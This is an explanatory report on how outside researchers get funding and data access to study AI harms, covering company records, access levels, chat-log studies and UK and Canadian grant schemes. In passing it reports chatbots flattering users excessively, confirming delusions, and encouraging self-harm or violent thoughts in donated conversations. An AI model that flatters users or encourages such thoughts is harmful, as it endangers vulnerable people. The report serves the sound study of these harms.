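# Government funding and data access for independent research on AI risks and harms

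## Why do outside researchers need public money and legal rights to study AI harms?

Independent research on AI is the study of AI systems by people who do not work for the companies that build them. Most are university scientists, but journalists and non-profit groups also do a good deal of this research. Some study harms that have already happened, such as dangerous medical advice or biased hiring. Others study possible future risks, such as a model that could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack.

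Nearly all outside researchers studying AI harms lack evidence that only a few companies hold. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contrasts chatbots with drugs and advertising. When a drug injures someone, a report goes into a public record, and a misleading advertisement stays in view for a regulator to act on, but a conversation with a chatbot such as ChatGPT leaves no such trace. About a third of American adults were using AI for health information or advice by March 2026, according to the same paper.

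### What the companies know

System data is any information a company holds about its AI system. Each kind would reveal a different sort of harm.

Usage data is the record of what people ask a system and what it answers, along with details such as the time, the model version and whether the user flagged the reply. DeVerna and colleagues retell the case of a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet, consulted ChatGPT, and replaced his table salt with sodium bromide. He ended up in hospital with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors did not learn that he had used ChatGPT until days into his treatment. They could not retrieve the conversation, so they never established what ChatGPT had told him.

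While one conversation can settle a single case, a large sample would show how common a harm is, which a government needs to know when it decides what to regulate. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, calls the lack of such knowledge the "use case information gap". Researchers can prove that a chatbot is able to give a harmful answer by attacking it with hostile prompts, a practice known as red-teaming, but this does not show how often it gives one to real people. In Nicholas's example from the 2024 US election, researchers found that leading chatbots gave wrong information about voter registration and polling places, and shortly afterwards Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering any election questions. Whether that protected voters or cut them off from useful answers depends on how many people were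 asking Gemini about elections and what they asked, which only Google knew. Nicholas concedes that even full logs have limits, because a request for an email chasing an unpaid bill reads the same whether it comes from a fraudster or from someone with an awkward client.

Incident records are a company's notes of what has gone wrong, from user complaints to conversations that its monitors flagged. A medical journal might publish a single bromide poisoning as an unusual case, but no individual doctor could see the pattern if the company's files held thirty similar complaints.

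A model's internals include its weights, the numbers that are set by training and determine how the model behaves, and its activations, the values computed while it produces an answer. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that might pander to its users' politics. Researchers who can only chat with it have to look for pandering in its replies, while those with access to its internals can check its activations for signs that it distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. Finding no such signs is stronger evidence against pandering than a large number of harmless-looking replies.

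Casper and colleagues cite researchers who searched widely used training datasets, the material from which models learn, and found hateful and sexual content that others had overlooked, some of it related to child abuse. The researchers could do this because the datasets were public, but companies rarely make public the data behind their leading commercial models.

Test results show what a company knew before it released a product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them excessively. An outsider with OpenAI's test results could have checked whether the company had detected the flattery before the public did.

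A company's internal documents show how it made its choices. For instance, if they reveal that the people whose judgements trained a model all came from one narrow group, a researcher knows which social biases to look for.

### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can examine depends on the access the company gives. Casper and colleagues applied the vocabulary of "boxes" from software testing to AI audits, and most later writing on the subject builds on their version.

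| Level of access | What the researcher can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and nothing more |
| Partial ("grey-box") | See some internal information as well, such as activations or the probabilities behind each word |
| White-box | See everything inside the model, including the weights, and retrain it |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Read code, training data, deployment details and internal test findings, and get help from the developers |

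The first three rows are successive levels of access to the model. The last row is a different kind of access. Usage data also falls outside those levels, and Casper and colleagues would presumably count it under deployment details. A researcher could have all of a model's weights and still not know what its users ask it. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company almost as employees do, have the fullest access to documents and staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes this arrangement as deep access to internal infrastructure, personnel and documentation, on terms agreed by the evaluator and the company.

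The meanings of these terms vary somewhat between papers. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to the logs, prompts and records of a running product without any view into the model, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in the table. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) keep the older meaning but reasonably treat background information and time as separate matters. Four days of deep access may be worth less than a month of shallow access, and two outside testers, one of them the British government's institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

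*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum for any audit, since it gives evidence about the actual system and carries fewer risks than stronger forms of access. That seems right, but there is disagreement about how often the minimum is enough.

### Why the gap does not close by itself

Companies decide what to publish, and they have reasons to publish little. Nicholas lists the main ones. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their sex lives and their employers' secrets, so sharing logs can seriously harm their privacy. Competitors can use logs to copy a product cheaply. And researchers may find that people use the product for ugly purposes, or that it works less well than advertised. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company that refuses to share logs is protecting its users' privacy or only protecting itself from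 unflattering findings.

Nicholas wrote in August 2024 that no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers. Some companies have since opened their own programmes, but DeVerna and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI companies still offer researchers no standard channel for collecting conversations. Developers have not become more open in general either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave an average of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the 2025 edition added new questions and graded some companies, including DeepSeek and xAI, for the first time. Usage and impact after release, the subjects that matter most for studying harm, were among those on which companies disclosed least. In a survey for the Coalition for Independent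 Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), 72% of independent AI researchers named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier to their work. The Coalition campaigns for access and surveyed its own members, so the figure describes people already affected by the problem.

Companies' terms of use hinder researchers who want to test AI systems from outside. OpenAI's *Education terms* forbid users to extract output automatically, circumvent rate limits or bypass safety measures. A fraudster might do all of these things, but so must a researcher who wants to send a chatbot ten thousand test questions to see whether its safeguards hold. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore asked companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) found that terms typically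 grow stricter with time. As an example, it notes that organisations have begun to try out AI in job interviews and police interviews, while the terms of some models prevent academics from testing these uses.

A company may change its mind and open up, but it can later restrict access again. Social media companies did both, which is the main reason many researchers now distrust voluntary access. From around 2010 the platforms offered free APIs (application programming interfaces, channels through which one program requests data from another), and researchers wrote thousands of papers using Twitter's alone. On 2 February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end within a week, as Hendrix reported in *Twitter API Changes Set to Disrupt Public Interest Research* (2023). Under the new prices, $100 a month bought 10,000 posts. A million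 posts a month, which academics had once received for free, cost $5,000, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025).

The Coalition surveyed 167 of the researchers affected. The Columbia Journalism Review's *What happened to academic research on Twitter?* (2023), an interview with one of the people behind the survey, reports that more than 100 projects were cancelled, halted or moved to other platforms. Botometer, an Indiana University tool for spotting automated accounts that Musk himself had cited, was also affected. About half of the respondents worried about legal action. Twitter, by then renamed X, had just sued a non-profit group that documented hate speech on the platform.

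Meta did the same a year later. It had owned CrowdTangle, a free tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram, since 2016, and it closed the tool on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Ortutay (2024) reported in *Meta axes misinformation monitor CrowdTangle despite watchdog warnings ahead of U.S. election* that dozens of groups had asked Meta to keep it running until January. Meta answered that CrowdTangle gave an incomplete picture and that its replacement, the Meta Content Library, was more comprehensive. The Library admits academics and non-profits but not most news organisations. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes how Meta's research access has historically left out public accounts with too few followers. Meta's own notice, *CrowdTangle* (2024), explains the Library as a way to meet new regulatory requirements for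 sharing data.

Researchers who study chatbots have more trouble getting data than those who lost access to Twitter's data. A determined team can still collect public posts from the web page by page, with some legal risk, but private chatbot conversations aren't posted online, so researchers can get them only from the user or the company.

### Three public means

Governments can help outside researchers in three ways. They can provide funding and computing power, so that researchers can afford the work without accepting money or computing credits from the company they are studying. They can set up AI institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because a company that would never show an unreleased model to a university may trust a state body to keep it secret. They can also give researchers a legal right of access, as the EU's Digital Services Act does, so that companies cannot refuse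 them.

Outside researchers need money, data and legal rights, and none of these can replace the others. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) set out to learn whether popular chatbots give different health answers to different kinds of patient. They invented patients who differed in location, beliefs and social circumstances, and adapted established questionnaires on subjects such as vaccination into long conversations. They ran into five barriers. Two were scientific problems: how to write prompts that draw out flattery, and how to judge an answer that is accurate but inappropriately reassuring. The other three came from the companies. Terms of use, rate limits and bot detection blocked large-scale testing. The team could not find out which signals, such as location, cookies or past chats, shaped a reply. The models also changed without any version number,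 so nobody could repeat the test. Two members of the team report grants from the US National Institutes of Health, but a larger grant would not have given the team the missing information. Researchers also need money to use data that is available. X continued to sell its posts after 2023, but few university departments can afford the $5,000 a month they cost.

### What "independent" means

Researchers may have money and data and still be following someone else's plan. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute took part in an international test of AI agents led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Its staff wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test material into Kiswahili, but the published record does not show Kenya running a model itself. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) use this case to distinguish taking part in an evaluation from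 having authority over it. They add that it does not prove Kenya was unable to repeat the test alone.

Research is independent when researchers are free to choose the question, the method and whether to publish. Adan and colleagues hold that neither the developer nor whoever supplies the computers and funds should control these choices. They also hold that researchers need the capacity to run and repeat the tests and the means to continue over time. A team can meet some of these conditions without the others, so independence is usually a matter of degree.

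The sharpest current dispute is over what outside evaluators can publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. They said they were worried about trade secrets, which is reasonable because an evaluator who works inside one laboratory may later work inside a rival. But the details a company most wants to keep secret can be the same ones readers need to judge how dangerous a model is.

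## What can researchers find out with each kind of access?

Outside researchers can answer some questions about AI harms with the same access as any customer, volunteers and money to pay them. To answer other questions, they need a company's records, or they have to make do with the conversations that some users choose to share.

### Experiments on public models

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far chatbots can shift political opinions. Several of the researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute and the rest at universities. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants rated political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of 19 models, each instructed to argue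 for a particular side on one of 707 issues. A control group had no such conversation. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference between the groups' average final ratings. Because they assigned participants to groups at random, they could attribute that difference to the chatbot.

The average effect was 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. Giving a model personal information about the participant, a tactic that worries many commentators, added less than half a point. Telling it to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points, but only 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under that instruction were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

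The team used only models that anyone can download or rent, but it learned more from the downloadable ones. With open models such as Meta's Llama, the researchers could give every model the same final training and compare sizes fairly. They found that ten times the computing power made a model about 1.8 points more persuasive. They could not make this comparison with commercial models, because outsiders cannot see how each company trains its own. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points, a bigger gain than the team would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Black-box access let the team measure this gain but not identify its cause, which only OpenAI knew.

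The study's main weakness is that it paid participants to take part. They could leave after two exchanges and stayed for seven on average, so the conversations evidently held their interest, but few people may seek out a nine-minute political argument with a chatbot without being paid. People may also not act on the opinions they give in a survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends this research from attitudes to actions, but no experiment of this type can measure how many people have such conversations of their own accord.

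### Studies of company records

Companies can count how often people confide in a chatbot or treat it as a friend. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, and no human read any of them. Each classifier was a language model given a narrow question, such as whether ChatGPT had called the user "honey" or "sweetie". The team focused on people who spoke to ChatGPT aloud, compared a random sample of them with the heaviest users, and collected 4,076 survey replies from the two groups.

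Emotional use was very uneven. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users the team followed triggered most classifiers rarely or never, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide these people. To find them, researchers need to know which conversations belong to the same person, which the company's account records show. OpenAI could also match the survey replies to the conversations. People who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests that the classifiers were detecting real emotional use, although the team had checked them against only a small set of examples.

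For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did comparable work at Anthropic with two outside researchers. They examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. About 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. In about one conversation in 300, the user appeared to be in a severely vulnerable state. In separate records of user ratings, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. A company that trains its models on such ratings may be rewarding the behaviour it wants to prevent.

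Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's, on a scale with only four levels. A classifier that rated every "moderate" case "severe" would still be within one level on those cases, and where severe cases are rarer than one in a thousand, that mistake could multiply their measured rate. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. They also examined each conversation in isolation, so they would have missed a user who acted on bad advice and never mentioned it again. They published their classifier instructions, so another company could run the same analysis, but a university could run it only on whatever conversations it had managed to collect.

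OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which had no outside co-authors, estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The company also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users around that time, according to a press report that Sharma and colleagues cite, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week.

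OpenAI cautioned that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve. It did not give a sample size or its classifiers' error rates. In the same post, it said that an updated GPT-5 fell short of the desired behaviour in suicide-related conversations about 65% less often than before. Here too, the company defined a good answer and measured its own progress towards it. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, but the clinicians who graded the answers agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

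### Why outsiders cannot check the 0.15%

Suppose OpenAI let an outside team pick users at random and look for signs of suicidal planning. If the true rate is 0.15%, a sample of 100,000 users would include about 150 cases. The count would vary by chance, but in 95 out of 100 such samples it would fall between about 126 and 174, which is within 16% of 150.

A team that wanted to come within a tenth of the true rate, between 0.135% and 0.165%, would need more people. The margin of error for a rate p in a sample of n users is z√(p(1 − p)/n), where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Setting this equal to rp, where r is the relative error that the team will accept, and solving for n gives:

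n = z²(1 − p) / (r²p)

n = 1.96² × 0.9985 / (0.1² × 0.0015) ≈ 256,000 users

Rarer harms require larger samples. For a harm ten times as rare, the team would need about ten times as many users.

This calculation assumes that the team can recognise every case correctly. In practice nobody can read the conversations of 256,000 people, so the team would use a classifier, and classifiers make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a classifier flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Take a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which would be respectable figures for such a subtle judgement. Applied to 100,000 users, it would give these results:

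| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of suicidal planning | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Users without such signs | 999 | 98,851 | 99,850 |
| Total | 1,134 | 98,866 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags are right. The general formula for this share, called precision, is:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

precision = 0.00135 / (0.00135 + 0.009985) ≈ 12%

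The false alarms outnumber the real cases because far more people could be flagged wrongly than correctly. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease. A team that only counted flags would report a rate of 1.1%, more than seven times the true rate.

If the team knew the classifier's error rates exactly, it could correct for them:

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

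The correction is very sensitive to small errors in the assumed specificity. If the true rate is 0.15% and the team assumes a specificity of 99%, it will estimate 0.26% if the specificity is really 98.9%, and 0.04% if it is really 99.1%. Even if the team knew the error rates perfectly, false alarms would add so much noise that it would need about 2.4 million users, not 256,000, to come within a tenth of the true rate.

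Real classifiers' flags can be right more than 12% of the time. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, used a classifier on messages from people who said that chatbots had harmed them, and then read every message it had flagged as suicidal or violent. The classifier was right about 69 of the 81 messages it flagged as suicidal (85%) and 82 of the 133 it flagged as violent (62%). They had set a strict threshold for these categories, which reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Counting the missed cases is much harder than checking the flags. In the table above, the 15 missed users are among 98,866 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read the conversations of about 6,600 people to find one.

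OpenAI can do this work because it has a complete list of users to sample from and the text of their conversations. Outsiders have neither, and users' privacy is a good reason for that. But OpenAI could publish its sample size, full definitions and classifier's error rates without exposing any conversations. Outsiders could then redo the calculations, though they would still have to trust OpenAI's inputs.

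### Shared and donated conversations

Researchers without access to a company's records can ask users directly for their conversations. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree twice that the team could record and publish what they typed. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the team gathered 1,039,785 conversations in 68 languages from 204,736 internet addresses. The team suspended GPT-4 from July to October 2023 for budget reasons.

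The number of those addresses is not far below the 256,000 users in the calculation above. But unlike a random sample of a service's users, WildChat represents only people who happened to find it and accepted its terms. Zhao and colleagues expect that most of them had some connection to IT, and that many came from the Reddit forums where the link circulated. Anonymity probably also attracted people with something to hide. Software flagged over 10% of users' messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content.

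WildChat misses most of the people whom researchers studying harm would want to find. It is unlikely to include people who use ChatGPT on a phone and have never heard of Hugging Face, or people who would discuss an illness or a failing marriage with a chatbot only if strangers couldn't read the conversation. WildChat contains only typed conversations, and just 3.7% of them go beyond ten exchanges, so researchers can learn little from it about people who talk to a chatbot for hours every night.

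Researchers long had no way to tell how unusual WildChat's users were, because there was no public record of ordinary users to compare them with. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) used private data from Microsoft, where Tomlinson worked and Hicke was an intern, to compare a later, larger edition of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. WildChat's users resembled the most active Copilot users far more than the occasional ones. In the last days of the two records, writing tasks made up about 55% of WildChat conversations and 12% of Copilot's. Part of that gap must come from the products, since people use a chatbot attached to a search engine to look things up. The later part of WildChat also contains large batches of near-identical requests that seem to come from programs. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat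 does not represent typical use, which they could establish only with a company's records.

WildChat is also ageing. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analyses 100,000 of its conversations, all from before May 2024 and mostly with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These conversations are a poor guide to how people interact with chatbots in late 2026.

People can also give researchers their own chat histories, a practice called data donation, which doesn't require the company's permission. Moore and colleagues used it to study delusions. They recruited through a survey and through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI, and obtained 391,562 messages from 19 users, one of whom had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. The team could see what chatbots had said to people in crisis, whereas the doctors in the bromide case never recovered their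 patient's chat history. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in a third of cases.

These percentages come from 19 people who already believed, or whose families believed, that a chatbot had harmed them. The team also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The data therefore can't be used to estimate how common such conversations are, and Moore and colleagues don't claim that they can. The team had no diagnoses for the participants, and four of every five conversations were with GPT-4o, an older model.

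Later work used donated transcripts to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 users who reported delusional spirals into 677 test conversations. It tested current chatbots on these, checking their replies for 16 kinds of behaviour linked to delusions, and found that the chatbots still showed such behaviour. A small donation can therefore become a test that anyone with black-box access can repeat on each new model. But because each test begins partway through a conversation that another chatbot has already led astray, it shows whether a new model would continue in that direction, but not whether it would lead a conversation there itself.

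### From a rate to a cause

Even if OpenAI's 0.15% figure were exactly right, it would not show that ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal. People already in despair may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is awake, and some may be safer for it. Losing a job can make someone both lonelier and more likely to spend the night talking to a chatbot. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles, reports that people with dependent habits of chatbot use tend to have more mental health symptoms. This pattern could appear whether chatbots caused the symptoms, the symptoms led people to chatbots, or something else caused both.

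The OpenAI and MIT project shows how usage records can mislead researchers about cause and effect. In ChatGPT's records, most signs of emotional use appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. To test whether the voice itself had an effect, Phang and colleagues ran a trial that randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, on personal topics, practical topics or anything they liked. Under these conditions, they found no clear evidence that voice made people more emotional, and ChatGPT itself gave more emotional replies in text than in either voice. They concluded that people who want an emotional connection choose the voice mode, which would explain the difference in the records.

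The trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) also had gaps. Only 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed it. On average, they were less lonely by the end but also socialised less, and because every group used ChatGPT, the team could not tell whether either change would have happened without it. The heaviest users reported more dependence and less socialising, but participants chose how much to use ChatGPT, and those who socialised less at the start tended to use it more. Like the records, the trial therefore could not show whether heavy use caused these outcomes.

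Researchers could also learn more by combining health data with chat records. Moore and colleagues had the conversations but no diagnoses. An earlier team that they cite searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have contributed to harm, but didn't see what the chatbot had told them. A study with both kinds of data, and patients' consent, could establish whether delusions began before or after heavy chatbot use. It could also compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots, and find harms that no chat record contains. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a user whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom, and who never connects the conversation with a diagnosis that comes too late.

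Linked records would still leave some doubt about the cause of harm in individual cases. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the psychiatrists knew their patient's history and that a chatbot had supported the delusions. They judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors, not the primary cause. They also called for long-term studies of whole populations to measure how common such harm is.

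An experiment would settle more, but no ethics board would let researchers assign people to a chatbot that they expect to be harmful. Researchers could instead give a new safeguard to half of a group and compare the halves, but detecting an effect on a rare harm takes a very large trial. If the safeguard cut an outcome from 0.15% of people to 0.075%, a trial would need about 31,000 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited more people than that in total, but only for nine minutes each, and this trial would have to follow people for weeks or months. A company could include enough people in an afternoon by changing the product for some of its users. Phang and colleagues, most of whose lead authors work at OpenAI, argue that users should be told about any experiment on their emotional well-being and should take part only if they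 choose to.

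## What do governments pay for?

Governments support outside research on AI mostly with grants, which are spent largely on salaries, and with time on large computers. Neither gives researchers access to company records, but most of the projects funded so far do not need these records because they consist of mathematics, surveys, workplace studies or experiments on models that anyone can download.

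### From call to payment

The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend, including future systems more capable than today's. The fund's published rules describe in unusual detail how public money reaches researchers.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* requires every project to address at least one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them in the first place. Both concern loss of control over AI. The subjects listed under them include cryptography, complexity theory, economics and game theory. The Institute explains in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately chose areas it thinks AI safety researchers underrate.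 A study of why models flatter their users could qualify, because the Institute accepts flattery as an alignment problem, but a count of how many users such flattery has harmed probably could not.

The UK AI Security Institute opened its Alignment Project fund on 30 July 2025 and gave applicants six weeks to apply. Universities, non-profits and companies in any country were eligible. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most doctoral students, but people without an employer could ask the Institute to match them with a host. According to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants first submitted a short form with 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and when, and 200 on the budget. The Institute judged these forms on relevance, feasibility, novelty, practical use and the team's ability to do the work.

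Each shortlisted applicant then spent three or four weeks improving the proposal with a "research sponsor", an expert the Institute assigned to advise on scope, methods and costs. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals, because they might have argued for projects they had helped to write. The other organisations paying into the fund could also score proposals by their own criteria.

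Successful teams received between £50,000 and £1 million. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the Institute's answers to applicants, allows spending on salaries, travel, a share of overheads, and licences for software, datasets or computing. It excludes lobbying and equipment meant mainly for use after the project ends. A team could therefore use a grant to buy data that a company sells, such as posts on X, but not chatbot conversations that no company will sell. When the UK government announced the fund, Amazon's cloud business offered up to £5 million in computing credits. Companies that applied could be offered investment in exchange for shares instead of a grant.

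Most projects were to last between six months and two years. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* explains that the Institute pays monthly in arrears, and only after the team has reported on agreed milestones. On a one-year grant of £450,000, the host spends about £37,500 a month and is reimbursed later. A large university can easily do that, but a small charity may need reserves or the single advance payment that the Institute allows in exceptional cases.

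The team typically has a monthly call with its sponsor. At the end of the project it submits a report, which the Institute checks against the agreed outcomes. The researchers own what they invent, but the funders may use it free of charge. The Institute told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on who was paying, and advised them to ask before releasing results.

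### The first round

The UK AI Security Institute funded 60 AI alignment research projects, with £27 million in total support, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101.

success rate = 60 / 800 = 7.5%

mean award = £27 million / 60 = £450,000

The true success rate is slightly lower, because there were more than 800 applications. Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, on the basis of the short form. Only about one in eight reached the shortlist, but 59% of those won a grant. The timetable allowed one week for assessing the forms, and unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback. These numbers do not show how much good research went unfunded, because nobody outside the Institute knows how many rejected proposals were good.

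The mean award is less certain. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as "available" when the grants were announced in February 2026, while a later version of the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says the money was awarded to "over 60" projects. If some of it is still unspent, the mean is below £450,000. Grant sizes also vary widely. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects in the scheme each received C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year.

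Public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia pay into the fund, as do OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The other contributors are philanthropic organisations and investors, among them Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and Renaissance Philanthropy. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The announcements do not list the amounts given by the other three companies, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the fund is public money or judge whether the companies' money affects the research.

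The winners came from eight countries. One is LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying, among other things, what an AI system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

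Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta, who leads one of the Canadian projects, is working on a problem similar to counting rare harms among users. Some AI model failures are so improbable that ordinary testing will never produce one, which makes it impossible to say whether one model is safer than another. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods from other fields that study rare events. Researchers could use these methods to estimate how often a model fails under test conditions, but they would still need usage data to learn how often real users create those conditions.

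The UK government said in February that a second round would open in summer 2026. The Institute has since said it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team that hired someone on a one-year grant cannot count on the same fund to keep paying them.

### Present harms and future ones

Other British and Canadian programmes put more of their money into problems that people already face.

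| Programme | Total | Size of award | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Future loss of control |
| Systemic AI Safety Grants (UK) | At most £4 million | Up to £200,000 | Harms now and in the next few years |
| Challenge Fund (UK) | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Misuse, failures in critical systems, human oversight |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | £2.5 million to £3.5 million in the 2026 call | Mathematical proof that systems are secure |
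| Research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$27 million | C$70,000 to C$165,000 a year for the main project grants | Mostly current and emerging harms, some alignment |

The Systemic AI Safety Grants were the UK AI Security Institute's first grant scheme. *Systemic AI Safety Grants scheme* says the 2024 call focused on areas such as healthcare, finance and energy, where AI might come into use within two to five years. The Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports 20 awards from over 300 applications, a success rate similar to the Alignment Project's, but outside scientists had more say in the selection than they did in that project. Britain's public research funders ran the assessment, and more than 150 external reviewers drew up a shortlist of 82. The Institute chose from the shortlist after an expert panel gave its view.

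Several of the winners study people at work. Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads a project on what workplaces need to deal with the risks of AI, and another team is studying how local governments adopt it. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute are examining how AI-made disinformation could cause public disorder after a terrorist attack or similar emergency. A team led from Southampton studies models that can work out where a photograph was taken, which might help stalkers. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham is developing ways to investigate AI incidents and learn from them. His project is directly relevant to the lack of incident records, though its methods will be of limited use if companies withhold the evidence.

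The Challenge Fund followed in March 2025, shortly after the Institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* stresses national security, misuse, the protection of critical systems, and human control over AI that acts on its own. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*, applicants had to propose work that would not happen without the money. The fund could pay for 25 projects at the maximum award, or more if teams asked for less.

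Safeguarded AI has more than twice as much money as the Alignment Project. It is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British state body for ambitious, risky research. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the programme aims to show that large groups of AI agents can model critical computer systems and verify that those systems are safe. The call open in autumn 2026 focused on whether mathematical proofs about software, traditionally slow work for experts, could become practical for cyber defence now that AI can help write them. This is safety research in a broad sense, but it concerns the security of computer systems and will reveal little about what chatbots do to their users.

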